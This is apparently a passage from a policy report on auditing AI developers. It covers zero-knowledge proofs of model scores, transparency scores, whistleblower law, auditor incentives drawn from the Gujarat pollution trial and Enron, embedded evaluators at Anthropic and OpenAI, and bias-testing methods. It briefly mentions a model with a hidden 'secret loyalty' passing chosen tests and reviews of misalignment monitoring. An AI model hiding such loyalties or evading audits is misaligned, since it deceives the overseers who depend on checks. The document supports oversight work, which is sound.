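Cryptography might let a company answer some of auditors' questions without giving them access to its weights. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company proves how its model scores on texts an auditor chooses.

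The standard score is the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. For a text made up of the words or word fragments x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, it is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The auditor can choose a different measure, such as the difference in loss between two sets of texts. An auditor looking for political slant might use matched passages praising each of two parties. If the average loss per fragment were 2.10 for one party and 2.45 for the other, the gap of 0.35 would suggest that the model finds praise of the first party more natural. It wouldn't prove that the model gives slanted answers.

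The scheme has eight steps:

1. The auditor chooses the measure and the range of acceptable scores. The company turns the model's design and the measure into a fixed set of equations.
2. The company sends the auditor a commitment to the weights. This works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't read the weights, and the company can't replace them.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
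4. The company runs the model on the texts and sends commitments to the score and to the intermediate results from each layer of the model.
5. Working backwards from the last layer, the company reduces a claim about each layer's output to one claim about its input and another about its weights.
6. The auditor checks each reduction and makes sure that the claims about neighbouring layers match.
7. The auditor checks the remaining claims against the commitments and the test texts.
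8. The auditor accepts the result if every check succeeds and the score is in the agreed range.

The company has to commit to its weights before it sees the texts, or it could train the model to do well on them. The auditor can check billions of calculations quickly because the scheme represents tables of numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. If the auditor tests a point chosen at random from about 2²⁵⁵, a false table will almost certainly fail.

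Liang and colleagues estimate that for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, and each proof takes another 41 to 59 seconds. For a model with 13 billion weights, a proof takes 131 seconds. The auditor can check any of these proofs in under half a second. Kaizen, an earlier system that proves the training process itself, takes 882 seconds per training step for a model with only 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

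These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, and nobody timed a complete proof. They are for texts of 512 word fragments, or roughly a page. With the 13-billion-weight model, a thousand such texts would take about 36 hours if each needed its own proof. Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion, so a model with a trillion weights would need 34 to 39 hours on one chip if the trend held. A large developer could spare that much computing time, but Liang and colleagues tested nothing close to that size.

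A more serious problem is that the proof covers a copy of the weights with its numbers rounded to integers, and does not show that the company serves that copy to customers. Other schemes can prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights, but the company would have to produce a proof for each answer. The auditor could instead compare the public model's answers with those of the audited one, a check that Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2.

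Proofs about weights also don't detect changes made outside the weights. xAI altered Grok's politics through the system prompt, so a proof about its weights would have stayed valid. A model with a secret loyalty could also score perfectly on every text the auditor chose. Zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to narrow questions on which a company refuses all other access.

### What companies tell the public

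Most people will never have special access and must rely on what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 89 per cent of the decisions. Companies could then challenge their scores.

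The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for information before they buy, an option that people like the Houston teachers don't have.

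Companies published the least about some of the records most relevant to power. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used to build their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on every compute indicator. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organisation chart for the teams behind their main model. Only Amazon and IBM said whether they gave anyone specialised access and roughly how many users had it.

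Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made the test harder by adding 55 indicators and leaving only nine unchanged. Participation is better evidence that companies have become less open. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. AI21 Labs scored highly but stopped disclosing its training compute, which it had published a year earlier.

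A company with a low score may still open its records to inspectors in confidence, but outsiders then have to trust what the inspectors report.

### Protecting employees and outside researchers

An employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that a record is false or missing, but speaking up can cost them money. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

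California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate, but the Act doesn't protect them if they go to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A separate California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

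Neither of these laws would protect staff who report certain abuses of power. Suppose an engineer learns that the chief executive has ordered staff to make a chatbot favour one political party. The order may be legal and puts nobody in physical danger, so the engineer could be fired for reporting it and have no remedy under either law. Legislators could close this gap by protecting anyone who reports a secret change to a model's loyalties or political behaviour, even if the change is legal.

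The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects disclosure to the public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report. But it too protects only disclosures about breaches of the law.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff and, at the highest assurance level, rewards for reporting stolen models or unaccounted compute. Rewards make sense where employees hold valuable company shares, because protection from dismissal doesn't compensate them if their report lowers the share price.

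Researchers outside the company face different risks. A developer can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing for political bias may not count, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI from a copyright law against bypassing technical locks.

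The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to certain data from very large online platforms, but a right to data doesn't protect researchers who test a model. Brundage and colleagues call for legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted practices. A developer can also promise not to sue, and developers earn credit on the transparency index for publishing a policy on this. A law would be more dependable, because a company can withdraw its promise when it dislikes the findings.

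## Choose, pay and protect the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still write a misleading report if an honest one would lose it business. The Joint Commitment leaves each AI company to hire its own auditor, and under Illinois law the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Large companies hire their financial auditors in much the same way.

### Why auditors please their clients

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and can expect four more years of work if its report is mild. A harsh report puts that $4 million at risk, while a dishonestly mild one costs the auditor money only if somebody finds out. If exposure would cost it $10 million in lost business and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 40 per cent for an honest, harsh report to pay better.

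Auditors rarely need to lie outright. They can choose easy tests, accept a weak explanation or describe a serious fault in gentle words. Companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency attracts clients. There are several ways to change these incentives:

| Arrangement | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | With few qualified auditors, the same ones keep coming back |
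| Payment from a common pool | The fee no longer depends on pleasing the client | The company may offer side payments, and whoever runs the pool gains influence |
| Re-checks | A second team repeats some of the work and may expose a false report | Some judgements are hard to repeat |
| Rotation | No auditor depends on one client for long | A new auditor has to learn how the company works, and future clients still prefer leniency |
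| Licensing | A regulator can exclude bad auditors | It has little effect if nobody checks the reports |
| Public inspectors | Inspectors have no client to lose | They may lack expertise or face political pressure |

The best evidence on these measures comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most of these plants hired and paid a private firm to do it. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

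Auditors and people at the plants said an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half at random and changed the rules for them:

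1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

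Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new rules had just attracted more honest auditors.

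About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants with the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They were most at risk from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

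Rotation and licensing evidently did little by themselves, since Gujarat already had both. The trial can't show which of the new measures mattered most because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. For instance, a plant can still bribe an auditor who is paid more but not re-checked. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

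### How far the trial carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other sectors, and AI differs from factory pollution in at least three important ways.

AI has few tests like those for chimney emissions, where two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Records are easier to re-check than such judgements. A second team could recount a company's compute ledger, compare a list of models with the servers that run them, or repeat a test on a stored copy of the model.

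There are also far fewer AI companies than factories. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified five readings, each with a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, had a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67 per cent chance that somebody would re-check at least one of them. If an AI auditor examines one developer a year and a regulator re-checks every fifth audit, the chance is only 20 per cent, below the 40 per cent that the auditor in the earlier example needed to keep it honest. The regulator should therefore re-check part of every AI audit.

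The third difference is the penalty. Gujarat's regulator took 4,269 actions against plants in the sample between 2008 and 2011, from warning letters to orders cutting off power. Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was likely to act on them. A frontier developer facing a maximum fine of $1 million has much less reason to change, even if its auditor is honest.

The trial's finding about auditors themselves still holds. They responded strongly to who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, and there is little reason to expect AI auditors to be immune to these pressures.

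### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The act also required a new partner to take charge of each company's audit every five years and had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor.

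The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its rules. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through levies.

But companies still pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. As late as 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

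Two decades of licensing and inspecting auditors have had mixed results. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures overstate the problem because inspectors concentrate on risky audits. A deficiency also means only that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, which may still have been correct. But the figures do suggest that careful auditing has not become routine.

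Inspections of auditors have also been compromised. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. It then revised some of its work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by its staff on training exams.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which might have prevented the KPMG scandal. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from more auditing, although the proposal would also subject those organisations to inspection. California's registry of AI auditors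 could supply part of the licensing, but it lets AI companies choose their own auditors.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let in embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. Previously, evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

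In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives details of the terms.

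OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
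|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR staff | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo Research for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, tests and documents |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A topic agreed with each organisation; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
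| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research may talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | For Transluce, intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

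OpenAI keeps much more control. It must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness for anyone worried about concentrated power. If Transluce found a powerful model that only forty people in the company were using, as in the earlier example, it could tell the committee about its results but not the public. It might not find the model at all, since its job is to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

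Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

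The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the pilot and the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. A pilot can reasonably start small, and OpenAI's intentions will be easier to judge in early 2027, when the company and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with deeper access.

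OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for misconduct, where it mainly gives the company time to prepare its defence.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. One appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, but METR had done the work earlier and without embedded access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on an internal version of a report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

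The section under review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The claim closest to the danger of a secret loyalty is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

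Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a fairly light review of confidential material therefore gave outsiders a warning they could not have got from the published report, although the public had to rely on the reviewers' judgment.

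METR had much more access for a second review, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research to a dangerous degree. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still withhold. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

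This is awkward for readers, who most need to see the evidence when experts could reasonably interpret it differently. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, well beyond the narrow categories it had announced in October. It is too early to tell how much METR can publish under those categories.

### Capture, redaction and scarce expertise

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that embedded evaluators can stay impartial. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a desk and join Friday staff drinks become almost friends with the people they should criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Capture happens when auditors or regulators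 come to serve those they are meant to check.

Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom bank regulators station in the largest banks, but the comparison also supports the critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a report on its own supervision, which found that its staff had been too deferential to banks. Unlike METR's staff, who have no government employer and no legal power over Anthropic, those examiners worked for a public body with legal powers.

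In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues more broadly that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that equally close ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor.

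The charge that METR lacks authority is correct, since Anthropic invited it in and could ask it to leave. Whether METR lacks independence is harder to assess. Its reviews contain criticism that a fully captured auditor would probably have left out, but nobody can tell how much harsher an auditor with no ties to Anthropic might have been.

Keeping auditors away from employees would be a poor remedy. Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. It would be better to replace the embedded auditors every year or two and have colleagues who have never worked at the company decide what the report says. Auditors could also disclose friendships and past jobs, as financial auditors disclose financial interests.

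Chiodo and Edwards are also suspicious of redaction. Chiodo said a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical. Amodei has promised that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

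These protections help, but the company still decides first what to redact. Some redactions are clearly justified, such as those of customers' names or instructions for breaking into a system. A better rule would let a third party settle disputes after reading the full text. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does something like this for Transluce, though it belongs to the foundation's own board. An outside regulator would be more independent.

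The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the unmatched roles. By that standard, six people could cover only part of a frontier company, and METR is now working inside two such companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work they lack the expertise to do. This would let a small organisation borrow a chip specialist for a month, but it would not increase the total number of specialists.

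The evaluators acknowledge some of these limits. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### Pay auditors without making them dependent

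METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers compute costs and provides equipment and workspace.

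An evaluator that refuses payment from the company it evaluates removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still needs the company to give it access, or it can't do the work its donors support. The company can punish a critical evaluator by inviting someone else next time.

Other evaluators do get paid. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic, training its staff to use Claude and selling related services to clients. Andersen, whose consulting arm became Accenture, was in a similar position at Enron, where its consulting was worth more than the audit. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate,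 so Anthropic should at least publish how much other business it does with Accenture.

A common pool would be cheap. If five developers each had a yearly AAL-2 audit costing $1 million, and re-checks added a fifth to the bill, the total would be $6 million a year. A regulator could fund the pool with a levy proportional to each developer's spending on compute, so a company that builds powerful models but sells nothing would also pay.

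Auditors also need protection from dismissal. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must tell the SEC within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's description. AI law could copy this rule and go further by giving each auditor a fixed term of, say, three years, which the company could end early only with the regulator's consent. The company should also need that consent to cut off an auditor's accounts or its access to staff, since either could end an audit without a formal dismissal.

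## Test a system in use and read the result

An auditor whom the company can't dismiss still has to choose what to test and how to interpret the results. Much of this work needs only black-box access, so journalists, academics and users can do it without the company's consent.

### From a suspicion to a report

Kun describes seven stages of an audit, which Ojewale and colleagues proposed after interviewing practitioners and reviewing 435 auditing tools. They fit into five steps, applied here to a program that screens job applicants:

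1. **Find the harm and the target.** Rejected applicants may not know that a program screened them. The auditor has to establish that the employer uses one, which version it is, and whom it might harm.
2. **Fix the standard.** The auditor decides what result would count as a failure. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the data can make almost any system pass or fail.
3. **Collect data.** The company may provide records or a way to query the program. Otherwise the auditor has to gather its results from outside.
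4. **Measure.** The auditor compares the results for each group and checks how easily chance could explain a difference.
5. **Report.** The findings go to people who can act on them, in terms that those affected can understand.

Kun points out that the seven stages include no discussion with the company and no later change to the system. Auditors should at least let the company reply before they publish, because it may spot a mistake.

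The people who use a system are often the first to notice a harm. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, American Airlines' computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's staff learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour American's flights. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

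Few executives are as frank as Crandall, so auditors usually have to infer a bias from a system's results.

### Matched pairs

The standard way to test a system in use comes from housing research. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sent out pairs of testers, matched as closely as possible except for race, and compared how landlords treated them. Researchers later did the same with job applications, sending employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names such as Emily and Lakisha. If Emily gets more replies over many applications, the name is the most likely reason.

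Human testers always differ in more than one way, and a tester who expects discrimination may unintentionally provoke it. Software avoids both problems because it can submit the same application thousands of times and change only the name. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney tested which advertisements Google showed for different names, and found that those for Black-sounding names were 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record than those for white-sounding names.

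Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways to audit an algorithm. Only the last two imitate the matched-pair test closely.

| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | The code may reveal little until it runs on real data |
| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or collects their results | Users misremember, and a difference may have many causes |
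| Scraping | Sends automated queries and records the results | No random assignment, and legal risk |
| Sock puppets | Runs programs that pose as different users | Legal risk, and false data enters the system |
| Crowdsourcing | Recruits people to carry out set tasks | Cost |

Code audits are a weak way to find bias because engineers don't write explicit rules such as "reject women", and bias can come from the data as much as from the program. Experts can also disagree about what code does, as programmers did publicly when Reddit published part of its ranking code.

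Sandvig and colleagues favoured crowdsourcing, partly because a person using a website is less likely to break computer-crime law than a program doing the same thing, a distinction they called absurd. The legal risk has shrunk somewhat since 2020, when a federal judge in Washington ruled in a lawsuit brought by Sandvig and other researchers that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

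Housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, so no single landlord had much reason to fight the result. An algorithm audit usually names one company, which may dominate its market. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition", especially from companies with something to hide.

### The impact ratio

Suppose an employer's program selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 30 of 250 from another. The selection rates are 20 and 12 per cent. The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

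0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60

This ratio is below the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires. To reach 0.80, the program would have had to select 40 people from the smaller group. New York City's law on hiring tools uses the same ratio.

Now suppose the program selects 20 of 100 applicants and 3 of 25. The ratio is still 0.60, but one more success in the smaller group would raise it to 0.80. To check whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor can divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by luck alone:

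z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined, which is 0.184 in both cases.

- With 1,250 applicants, z = 0.08 ÷ 0.027 ≈ 2.9.
- With 125 applicants, z = 0.08 ÷ 0.087 ≈ 0.9.

Statisticians usually start to doubt that a result is due to chance when z is above about 2. If someone drew 23 of the 125 names from a hat, three or fewer would come from the smaller group about 27 per cent of the time. With 1,250 names and 230 drawn, 30 or fewer would come from the smaller group only about 0.2 per cent of the time. At these selection rates, the auditor would need about 590 applicants for z to reach 2.

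A result like this from a small sample doesn't clear the employer, because a real bias would often produce it too. The auditor should collect more data, or run matched-pair tests if the employer has few applicants.

Large samples have the opposite problem. A program that selects 20 per cent of 10,000 men and 17 per cent of 10,000 women has a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 and passes the four-fifths rule. Yet it selects 300 fewer women than men, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

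The ratio also doesn't measure how well the program chooses employees. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says that under American civil rights law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. A program that chose people by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 without measuring anything the job requires. A low ratio may have a legitimate explanation if the program tests a skill the job needs. The ratio also leaves out people who were discouraged from applying.

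Finally, a ratio can hide unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Say an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 30 Black men, 10 Black women, 10 white men and 30 white women. The ratio is exactly 1 by both race and sex, but Black women are selected at a third of the rate of white women.

The four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978, is also losing official support in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach conflicts with the Civil Rights Act, and the government's personnel office then removed references to them from its rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC also planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in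 November 2026. Law360's *Employment Authority* adds that a discrimination case about neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than another is headed to the Supreme Court. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but they may have to justify the threshold themselves, and a company that fails may have less to fear.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known audit of a commercial AI product tested for this kind of hidden unfairness. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold them to software developers.

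Lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of one existing set of test photographs and 86 per cent of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by sex and skin type and sent them to each program in April and May 2017.

Microsoft's program misclassified 6.3 per cent of the faces overall, but 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

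In December 2017 the auditors sent the companies their paper with the names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

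| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed about as well as the named companies had a year earlier. This suggests that public naming worked, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they released their updates. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, since none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem.

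But the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from publicity. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. The auditors also didn't choose at random which companies to name. A stronger study would test ten companies, name five at random, and test all ten again later, although this would mean keeping quiet about known faults in the other five.

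The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. The auditors hadn't shared their photographs, but the paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the set and tune its program to it. A later government study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Some made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

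IBM's figures show why an auditor should repeat a company's tests. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers in which its program was more than 99 per cent confident.

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of Congress about the "corporate hostility" that followed her published research on bias in an AI product. Fixing the errors did not reduce the companies' power over the people whose faces they analysed, and a more accurate program may even be more useful for surveillance.

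### Testing a chatbot

Gender Shades could mark each answer right or wrong, but political questions have no answer key, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The New York Times dealt with the lack of an answer key by comparing Grok's answers under successive system prompts, varying the prompt as a résumé test varies the applicant's name.

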